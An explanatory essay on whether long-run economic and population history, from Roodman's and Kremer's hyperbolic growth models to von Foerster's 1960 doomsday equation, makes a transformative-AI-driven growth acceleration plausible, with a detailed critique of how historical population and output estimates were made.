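# Macrohistory and the possibility of transformative AI

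## What long-run history is asked to show about AI

Macrohistory is the study of patterns in human societies over centuries or millennia. Its best-known authors in the early twentieth century compared whole civilisations. Oswald Spengler, in *The Decline of the West*, treated them as organisms that grow, age and die. Arnold Toynbee, in *A Study of History*, examined about twenty of them to find out why they rose and broke down. Most historians avoid work on this scale. David Christian, in *The Trajectory of Human History*, attributes this to the dominance of disciplines and sub-disciplines in modern scholarship.

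Researchers in newer macrohistory often look for a short equation that reproduces a long series of figures. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026), for example, describes the territory of empires with an S-shaped growth curve plus a drag that grows exponentially, so an empire expands, peaks and then shrinks. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world population and output between 1 and 1973 CE with curves that get steeper throughout.

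Some researchers have used figures of this sort to help forecast whether advanced AI will change the pace of humanity's growth. That pace changed when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, and the question is whether this record makes another change on the same scale plausible, likely, or neither.

### Transformative AI as a historical comparison

The usual term, "transformative AI", is defined by comparison with past changes. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He reached the definition by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether a cause being considered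 for grants could lead to anything comparable. For most causes, he thought the answer was no.

The definition depends on an AI system's effect on the world, not on how the system works or whether it thinks like a person. A system that speeds up one important field of science and can do little else would qualify if its effect were large enough. The term is therefore broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", which are defined by a system's abilities. Judging whether a system qualifies also requires a view of how large the two revolutions were.

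Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size. They could perform, for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the transition. The test about jobs and wages is the only one that doesn't depend on a comparison with past transitions.

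It is unclear how large a change must be to count as transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like, and *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most readers pictured something much too small. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

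Others have tightened the definition. Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to Karnofsky the condition that the transition take much less time than earlier ones, but his 2016 wording doesn't include it. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, replaced the comparison with a growth rate. Her definition is AI that makes gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20–30% annually. At that rate, the world economy would double every three or four years.

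### The outside view

Judging AI by past revolutions is a use of the outside view, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished from the inside view. Forecasters taking the inside view start from the details of the case at hand, while those taking the outside view set most of those details aside and look at how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. In an example from LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, someone can do a fifth of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. All of this person's earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, so the outside view gives an estimate of thirty days.

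*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the remedy, the outside view, gives a rough idea of the answer if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Someone planning a project can look up dozens of earlier projects, but someone asking about transformative AI has two revolutions or, counted another way, some 12,000 years of estimated output.

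### The record in outline

The forager population grew too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) uses population estimates of 125,000 for 1 million BCE and 3.34 million for 25,000 BCE. At that rate, the population doubled on average about once every 200,000 years, though he regards all figures before 10,000 BCE as especially uncertain.

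Growth picked up after people began to farm. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same research, puts gross world product at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. (The earlier figure is 4 million people times $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence.) That is between fifteen and sixteen doublings in 12,000 years, the latest of which took only from 2000 to 2019. Tom Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that annual growth in these data first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took 6,400 years and the second about 500.

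Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so extra output mostly supported a larger population. Since then income per person has grown steadily too. Roodman finds that it grew by an average of 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820. Davidson gives about 2% a year since 1900 for the frontier, the countries with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology, and sees no sign of acceleration. Frontier growth matters here because it cannot come from copying other countries. The world average, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts at 2.07% a year for 1950–2024, also includes growth from poorer countries catching up.

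A forecaster who relies on the last 150 years expects growth at the frontier to continue at roughly 2% a year, while one who relies on the last 12,000 years expects growth to speed up again. Roodman treats the steady forecast as the inside view, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. But that forecast also relies on an average of past cases. Much of the dispute is about how far back the reference class should go.

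### Growth that speeds itself up

A single equation covers both expectations. Let *y* be the size of the economy (or of the population) and *t* the time in years:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

The left side is the amount the economy adds per year. The constant *s* sets the pace, and *B*, the scale effect, determines how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by *y* gives that growth rate, *s·y*<sup>*B*</sup>.

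If *B* is zero, the economy grows at the same percentage rate for ever, whatever its size. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is superexponential, and this equation produces a kind called hyperbolic growth. With *B* = 1, each doubling of the economy doubles its growth rate. With *B* = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE, each doubling raises the growth rate by 46%.

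For any positive *B* the equation has the solution

$$y = \left[\,sB\,(t_c - t)\,\right]^{-1/B}$$

As *t* approaches the date *t*<sub>c</sub>, the bracket shrinks to zero and *y* goes to infinity. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues drew attention to this singularity in 1960, when they fitted the curve to world population.

Doubling times make the behaviour easier to see. Each doubling takes 2<sup>−*B*</sup> times as long as the one before, which is half as long for *B* = 1 and about 68% as long for *B* = 0.55. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years:

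| | *B* = 0 | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1,000 years | 683 years | 500 years |
| Third doubling | 1,000 years | 467 years | 250 years |
| Tenth doubling | 1,000 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Infinity after | never | about 3,150 years | 2,000 years |

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on never passes 2,000. The total time is the first doubling time divided by (1 − 2<sup>−*B*</sup>). Most of the growth comes very late. If *B* = 0.55 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the economy grows about a thousandfold in the first ten doublings, which take about 3,085 years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take the last 70 years.

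Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) starts from the same equation, writing *r* for 1 + *B*, then considers other growth rules. If the yearly addition is proportional to *y* log *y*, each doubling of *y* adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. *y* still eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date. A forecast of infinity therefore depends on the form of the equation as well as on evidence that growth has sped up.

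A close fit to past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* fits a simple hyperbola, the case *B* = 1, to world output from 1 to 1973 CE. The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the data but reaches infinity in 1987. The paper's preferred curve for output is a quadratic hyperbola, which corresponds to *B* = 0.5, close to Roodman's figure.

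Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Physicists often take a singularity as a sign that a model must break down before that point, and he suggests reading hyperbolic models the same way. A hyperbola could describe part of a trajectory well and then fail near some limit, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-shaped curve. Roodman names one omission from the equation, the time people need to adopt an innovation. Such delays rule out infinity but still allow an enormous increase.

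### One accelerating process, or a few jumps

The equation describes one continuous process. If that account of history is right, farming and industry were episodes in a single ongoing feedback, and *B* was always above zero. In the rival account, history consists of a few growth modes, long periods that each have their own roughly constant growth rate, with jumps between them. People can still disagree about the two accounts because both have to fit the same sparse figures.

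If growth rises with size, the constant frontier growth since 1900 is an anomaly that needs an explanation, whereas if history moves in jumps, steady growth is expected within a mode. The open question in the second case is when another jump might come.

Karnofsky discusses the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. His best guess is that the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, but ambiguously. He thinks either continuous acceleration or a series of separate growth modes would answer people who dismiss transformative AI because it would break a pattern of constant growth, though he concedes that separate modes would make his case somewhat weaker.

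### Possible, likely, and caused by AI

Arguments from long-run history often treat three separate claims as one: that a large acceleration is possible, that it is likely this century, and that AI would cause it.

The historical record is most useful as evidence that growth could accelerate again. The world economy's growth rate has risen about a hundredfold since 5000 BCE, so anyone who assumes the present rate is fixed has to explain why the earlier changes don't count against that view. Karnofsky makes this argument, and thinks it a mistake to dismiss a third epochal transition as unprecedented when there have been two in the last 10,000 years. But annual growth of 30%, Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth, is far above anything the world economy has achieved, and past accelerations do not establish that every further one is feasible.

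Long-run history alone cannot settle how likely transformative AI is this century, because the answer ranges from about 2% to near-certainty depending on the model used. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions are treated as two events spread evenly over 10,000 years, the chance of another in any given century is about 2%. Fitting Roodman's model to output figures for roughly the same period gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. The even spread is probably too cautious, since each revolution sped up innovation and so, as Karnofsky argues, may have made another more likely. Karnofsky's own 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years came mainly from discussions with AI researchers about unsolved technical problems.

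In a survey that Davidson cites, however, every economist thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. He does not consider this decisive, because the organisers showed the economists growth data only for 1900–2000 and did not raise advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

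Output figures alone cannot identify AI as the source of the next acceleration; that requires a theory. In Davidson's theory, more ideas once led to more output, which led to more people and so to more ideas, until families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI systems that could substitute for human workers and researchers might restore this feedback loop. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible channel for an explosion in growth, but he takes the instability of his model as a warning of possible collapse too. Growth could also accelerate for other reasons. Karnofsky's list of potentially transformative developments includes very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing.

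## How world population and output are estimated back to 10,000 BCE

Modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century, and national accounts only in the twentieth. To estimate output for earlier dates, researchers multiply estimated population by estimated average income. Both estimates involve a good deal of guesswork.

### Counting people before censuses

The earliest population figures come from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. He estimated that there were a million people in 300,000 BCE by assuming that they occupied 85 million square kilometres at a density of 0.012 per square kilometre. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) called Deevey's figures "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer estimates. Roodman examined the newer estimates and kept Deevey's. One relied on genetic evidence of a population bottleneck two million years ago,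 but such evidence indicates how many ancestors of today's people were alive then, not the total population. Another put the population at half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, apparently because of an arithmetic error, since the area and density in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million.

The usual source for population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They acknowledged that they knew of almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing usable for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they gave earlier figures for both. They worked backwards from the first census, assumed that similar countries grew at similar rates, or estimated how many people a region's economy could have supported. For Afghanistan, they used half the population of Iran at every date before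 1900.

McEvedy and Jones also defended their low world total for 1 CE partly by arguing that it fitted the rising curve they expected population to follow. Anyone who fits a growth curve to their totals is therefore partly recovering their assumption.

McEvedy and Jones estimate that England's population grew by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700. In *The Population History of England* (1981), E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration, and found that it shrank by 0.07% a year over the same period. England is one of the best-documented countries of the time, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

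Roodman finds that world totals by different authors rarely differ by more than 30%, but he explains that later authors copied earlier figures, adjusted them or extended them further back. The best-known models of long-run growth also share much of their data. Michael Kremer built his 1993 series from Deevey's figures for the remote past and McEvedy and Jones's for 10,000 BCE to 1900. Roodman uses the same two sources, and *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (J. Bradford De Long, 1998) uses Kremer's series. De Long warned that agreement between the estimates doesn't make them correct.

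The estimates agree less closely for some dates. *Historical Estimates of World Population*, a table comparing the main series, gives totals for 1 CE from 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) to 400 million. De Long noted that one estimate for about 5000 BCE is roughly eight times the others.

In *Historical Population Estimates* (2002), the demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr traced the consensus on population growth since 1650 to Walter Willcox's work in the mid-twentieth century. Willcox wanted to show that European expansion had raised population worldwide in the seventeenth century, and they think this aim probably made him too willing to accept poorly supported numbers. They consider the figures for Africa before the twentieth century the most suspect.

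### HYDE and its error ranges

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) maps past population and land use, mainly for climate research. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that covers 10,000 BCE to 2015. Its estimates for years before 1950 also rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones, on Maddison (whose work on output is discussed below) and on the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, though they add many national sources.

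Unlike most authors, they give error ranges for their estimates, which are 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 95% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman gives the last figure as 100%, which is closer to the range they publish for that date. They based these percentages partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they don't say how likely the true values are to fall within the ranges.

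| Year | Kremer's series (millions) | HYDE estimate (millions) | HYDE range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 | 58 to 406 |
| 1000 | 265 | 323 | 176 to 568 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444 to 740 |

The difference between the two population estimates for 5000 BCE has a large effect on growth rates. In Kremer's series, population grows by about 0.0045% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year over the next 5,000 years, a sixteenfold acceleration. In HYDE the rates are about 0.03% and 0.05%, so growth does not even double. Both series show large population growth over the 10,000 years, but they differ on how much growth sped up in the second half, and a model of accelerating growth depends on the size of that speedup.

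### Estimating income

The economist Angus Maddison, who spent much of his career reconstructing national accounts, produced the standard estimates of income. His book *The World Economy* (2001) extended the world totals back to the year 1. For the premodern period he gave figures only for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700, and his next figures are for 1820, 1870 and 1913. He expressed them in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries.

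These estimates also rely heavily on assumptions. De Long writes that Maddison, in earlier work, assumed that from 1500 to 1820 income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and grew 0.2% a year in western Europe. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that he drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population figures before 1500. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* still uses Maddison's growth rates to extend its chart back before 1820.

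To extend the estimates back a million years, De Long inferred income from population growth. He reasoned that premodern economies were Malthusian, meaning that extra output mostly led to a larger population. If people had more children, or lost fewer of them, when they were slightly better off, then faster population growth indicates higher income.

To turn this into dollars, he compared Maddison's income figures with world population growth from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. In his table, a population that is hardly growing has an income per person of about $340. Population growth around 1 CE averages about 0.055% a year in his series, which adds $64 and brings the estimate to $404.

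Maddison later published his own figures for some of the same dates, which gave De Long's method a test:

| Income per person (1990 dollars) | 1 CE | 1000 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | 467 | 453 | 566 |
| De Long | 404 | 494 | 512 |

The two main sources, Maddison and De Long, disagree about whether people became richer or poorer during the first millennium, and about when most of the gain before 1500 took place. Maddison estimates that income per person fell by 3% from 1 to 1000 CE, then rose by 25% by 1500. De Long estimates that it rose by 22% and then by 4% over the same periods.

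Both columns are estimates, so comparing them can't show which is right. But Roodman has a good reason to distrust De Long's, because De Long estimated his relationship on a period when the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions, then applied it to a period when those conditions prevailed. Some historians object to the picture as a whole. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian, argues that considerable evidence contradicts De Long's specific assumptions about premodern income. When De Long reprinted the paper in 2014 as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, he said it needed updating because his thinking on a number of the issues had changed.

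De Long's preferred series includes a further adjustment. He estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in income since then by four. Income per person rises about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment, compared with between eight- and ninefold without it. Roodman leaves it out because products also became better and more varied before 1800, and he has no way to measure by how much. De Long's figures in the table above also exclude it, as does AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's data to examine whether growth could speed up again.

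### Roodman's series

Roodman starts from Maddison's figures for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he uses a subsistence income of $400 a year. Between these dates he has population estimates but no incomes, so he interpolates incomes by assuming that their logarithm rose in proportion to the logarithm of population.

Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, for example, population rises from 4 million to 170 million and income per person rises from $400 to $467. By 5000 BCE, population has reached 5 million, which is about 6% of the way from 4 million to 170 million on a logarithmic scale. Income is therefore also 6% of the way through its rise, at about $404 per person. Multiplying by 5 million people gives a world output of about $2 billion.

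This rule can get the direction of income changes wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. But world population fell between 1300 and 1400, so under Roodman's rule income falls too, from $551 to $541. Roodman points out this problem and checks his results against De Long's figures.

### Why a fit to output is largely a fit to population

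From 10,000 BCE to 1500, population in Kremer's series grows about 106-fold, while income per person, on Roodman's assumptions, grows about 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for some 93% of the growth in output. Fitting a curve to premodern output therefore mostly means fitting it to premodern population, so any errors in McEvedy and Jones's population estimates affect the fit.

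Hanson viewed this more favourably. He argued that if people consumed little more than subsistence until about 1500, reasonable population estimates are enough to give reasonable estimates of output. That seems fair for estimating the rough size of the economy, but it means that output and population are not independent records of acceleration. A model that fits both before 1500 therefore has little more support than a model that fits one.

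Roodman's output series has 36 observations since 10,000 BCE, but for the years up to 1500 it has only four separate values for world income per person, one of which is the assumed $400. The incomes in between are interpolated, so they add no evidence about how rich people were. A statistical method that treats them as new evidence will understate the uncertainty in its results.

Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures. HYDE gives estimates at regular dates for every part of the map, and he thinks much of this detail is interpolation between the same older sources. He does use HYDE's error ranges to weight his data, so the most ancient observations count about a third as much as modern ones.

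Estimates for widely spaced dates miss most of what happened between them. Maddison's income estimates for the years 1 and 1000 are equally consistent with a thousand years of stagnation and with a long boom followed by a collapse. In Kremer's series, the Black Death appears only as a 5% fall in world population between 1340 and 1400. A curve through such figures may be smooth more because the dates are far apart than because growth was steady.

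### Newer evidence

Recent research has improved the record mainly for Europe and for the last two centuries. Maddison filled in missing countries with what Federico and Tena (2023) call guesstimates. Federico and Tena have since compiled yearly population estimates for every polity from 1800 to 1938, using historical demographers' country-by-country corrections of official data.

Economic historians have returned to records of wages and prices to estimate past incomes. The French series now has strong coverage from 1280, based partly on records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Roodman uses France to represent the most advanced economies, but he has no French evidence from before 1 CE and uses his world figures for that period. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has also revised income estimates for western Europe. The revisions Roodman used did not include new world totals,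 so his world series still relies on Maddison's last estimates, from 2010.

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to track population where there are no written records. This work suggests that growth sped up at different times in different regions as farming spread. Estimating world population from such dates is much harder, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr saw little hope of reliable totals for any time before the eighteenth century.

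### How much faster modern growth is

Despite these uncertainties, modern growth was clearly much faster than premodern growth. The fastest population growth that HYDE's ranges allow between 1 CE and 1700 is from 58 million to 740 million people, or 0.15% a year, compared with about 1.3% a year in the twentieth century.

The same is true of output. If income per person had also quadrupled between 1 CE and 1700, far more than Maddison or De Long supposed, output would have grown by about 0.23% a year. In De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods, it grew by about 3% a year in the twentieth century. At that rate an economy grows nineteenfold in a century, whereas world population grew only two- to fourfold between 1 CE and 1700 on the central estimates. Some regions may have grown quickly for a few decades without this showing in the world averages, but the world as a whole cannot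 have sustained growth close to modern rates.

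## The feedback between population and ideas

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, described the long rise in population growth with a formula in *Doomsday*. They searched the literature for estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, dropped suspected duplicates, and kept 24.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be an exception. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and the best fit was

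$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles each time the years left until 2026.87 halve. The scale effect *B* is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

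That day was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation to draw attention to the danger of rapid growth and did not expect the population to become infinite.

### How the forecast turned out

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
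| 2020 | 26.6 | about 8 |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from the table in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last two are rounded and based on De Long's figure of 6 billion for 1998 and TechSpot's figure of 8.3 billion for 2026, from *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

The formula's predicted date has now passed, but for about three decades the formula underestimated the population. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says that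 the formula still did better than most demographers in the 1980s and that population began to lag behind it only around 1993.

The acceleration had ended well before 1993. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. In Kremer's table, actual growth averaged 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Population was about 13% above the curve in 1970, and it took another two decades of slowing growth to fall back to it. Anyone checking only the totals would have thought the formula still worked for some twenty years after growth stopped accelerating.

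How well the formula fits the more distant past is also disputed. Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that Charlemagne could have used it to predict to within 300 years when population would become infinite, and Napoleon to within 30. Birchenall replies that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The reason may be that growth later stalled. In Kremer's table, it ran at about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 200 BCE, fell to zero between 200 and 400 CE, and did not pass its earlier rate until after 1000. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, considers the fit exceptional only from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. He still thinks the curve may reflect a real feedback in which more people produced more knowledge and more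 knowledge kept more people alive.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

That feedback depends on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. Only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough, but any number can use its design. Inventing the design takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. A larger population therefore gets more benefit from each invention, and it also has more potential inventors.

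Inventors and rulers can rarely keep an idea to themselves for ever. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, give the example of iron. People in Asia Minor began regularly producing low-grade steel in the middle of the second millennium BCE, and the Hittite kingdom guarded its monopoly. The technique spread anyway and led to better ploughs and cheap weapons across a much wider area.

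For the feedback to work, extra ideas must also lead to extra people. In a Malthusian economy they do, because better technology produces more food. In England from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, and in Sweden in the eighteenth and nineteenth, higher incomes went with more births and fewer deaths.

The economist Ester Boserup proposed a different link between population and technology, in which people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow the old ones. Kremer objects that under this theory people should have put less effort into invention as they became richer, whereas income and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. In his own account, each person has some small chance of inventing something even without such pressure, so more people means more inventions.

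### From these assumptions to a hyperbola

Kremer's simplest model has three parts. Total output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *p*, with the amount of land fixed:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

The exponent *α* is below 1, so each additional person on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is *Y/p*, or *A p*<sup>*α*−1</sup>.

The Malthusian part is that population grows when income is above some level *ȳ* and shrinks when income is below it. Suppose that this adjustment is immediate. Income then always equals *ȳ*, and technology alone determines how many people there are:

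$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If *α* is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same income per person. Population therefore grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this case.

The last part concerns invention. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage, then technology's growth rate is proportional to population. With *g* as research productivity per person, that rate is *gp*. Combining it with the Malthusian result gives

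$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with *B* = 1.

Inventions spread between countries, even if slowly, so a country's technology depends on how many people live in all the places it learns from. The model therefore does not imply that the most populous countries should be the richest. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because its skills and institutions let it use technology from elsewhere.

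The assumption about invention is easier to challenge. Later inventions may be harder to make than earlier ones, and inventors may duplicate one another's work. Kremer therefore adopts a more general equation, which he develops from a proposal by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,p^{\psi}A^{\phi}$$

If inventors help one another, *ψ* is above 1, and if they duplicate each other's work it is below 1. The exponent *φ* describes how existing technology affects further invention. At *φ* = 1 a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. Below 1, that percentage falls as technology advances. The scale effect becomes

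$$B = \psi - (1-\phi)(1-\alpha)$$

Population growth can therefore keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find. If *ψ* is 1, *φ* is 0 and *α* is two-thirds, *B* is two-thirds. The acceleration is gentler, but the formula still reaches infinity.

The same data could in principle arise if technology accelerated its own growth regardless of population size. That would require *ψ* = 0 and *φ* of about 4, so each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Kremer rules this out because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War and its growth rate did not rise by anything like that much.

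### Population growth against population

Kremer tested the model on his population series, which starts with *Homo erectus* a million years ago. For each interval between two estimates, he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start of the interval. Over the full series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and close to zero when the population was near zero, as the model predicts. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, growth would not have risen with population in this way.

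Kremer then estimated the scale effect, *B*. Using data up to 1960 and giving longer intervals more weight, he got 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, about two standard errors above the value of 1 in his simplest model. Extending the data to 1980 gave 1.03. Without the weights, the estimates were 0.91 up to 1960 and 1.43 up to 1980. The estimates vary more across these reasonable choices than the standard error of any one of them suggests, and Kremer advised taking them "with a grain of salt".

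The positive relationship also appears in Deevey's series and in two others, and separately in Europe, China and India. It also holds before the industrial era, since population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and by 0.073% a year between 1 CE and 1600. However, the series draw on many of the same sources. Kremer argued that McEvedy and Jones's expectations worked against his result, because they pictured population levelling off after each great invention. But they also defended their total for 1 CE on the grounds that it fit a rising curve, which would work in his favour.

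Roodman's more technical objection is that Kremer's method treats the error in each interval as a separate addition to that interval's growth. In a model with feedback, a plague also lowers growth in later intervals, because fewer people have fewer ideas. Shocks compound, so extreme outcomes are more likely than the method allows. This makes the standard error of 0.112 unreliable, but it is no reason to think that population and growth are unrelated.

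A harder problem is that many things besides population increased over history. Writing, trade and legal protection for inventors could each have sped up invention. Kremer concedes that a series of particular events might explain the data, and that for some settings a simple exponential function of the date explains the data so well that population adds nothing. He prefers his model because it is simple and follows from an established theory of technology. Those are fair reasons, but with only one world history to study, researchers can't separate the effect of population from that of everything else that rose with it.

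### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer compared regions that became isolated from one another at the end of the last ice age. Melting ice raised the seas around 10,000 BCE and flooded the land bridges that had connected some of them. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500.

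If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more people and therefore more potential inventors, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations. Kremer also calculated how dense each region's population should have been by then, using a rate of invention he had chosen to match the Old World's actual density.

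| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with area, the chance of the four surviving populations falling in this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it would be 1 in 120.

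Those odds are less impressive than they look, because they are calculated as if nothing else about a region varied with its size. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. Land area could have mattered for those reasons even if the number of inventors made no difference, and five regions are too few to separate the explanations.

The model's predicted densities also fit some regions better than others. For the Americas, it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density. Matching the Old World requires a pace of invention more than six times what Kremer's regression on world population implies. He suggests several causes, such as underestimating the population in 10,000 BCE and counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite very limited contact across the Sahara. Starting with 10 million people instead of 4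 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa separately raises the predicted density for the Americas to about 0.2. This is much closer to the estimate, but he made these changes after seeing the mismatch.

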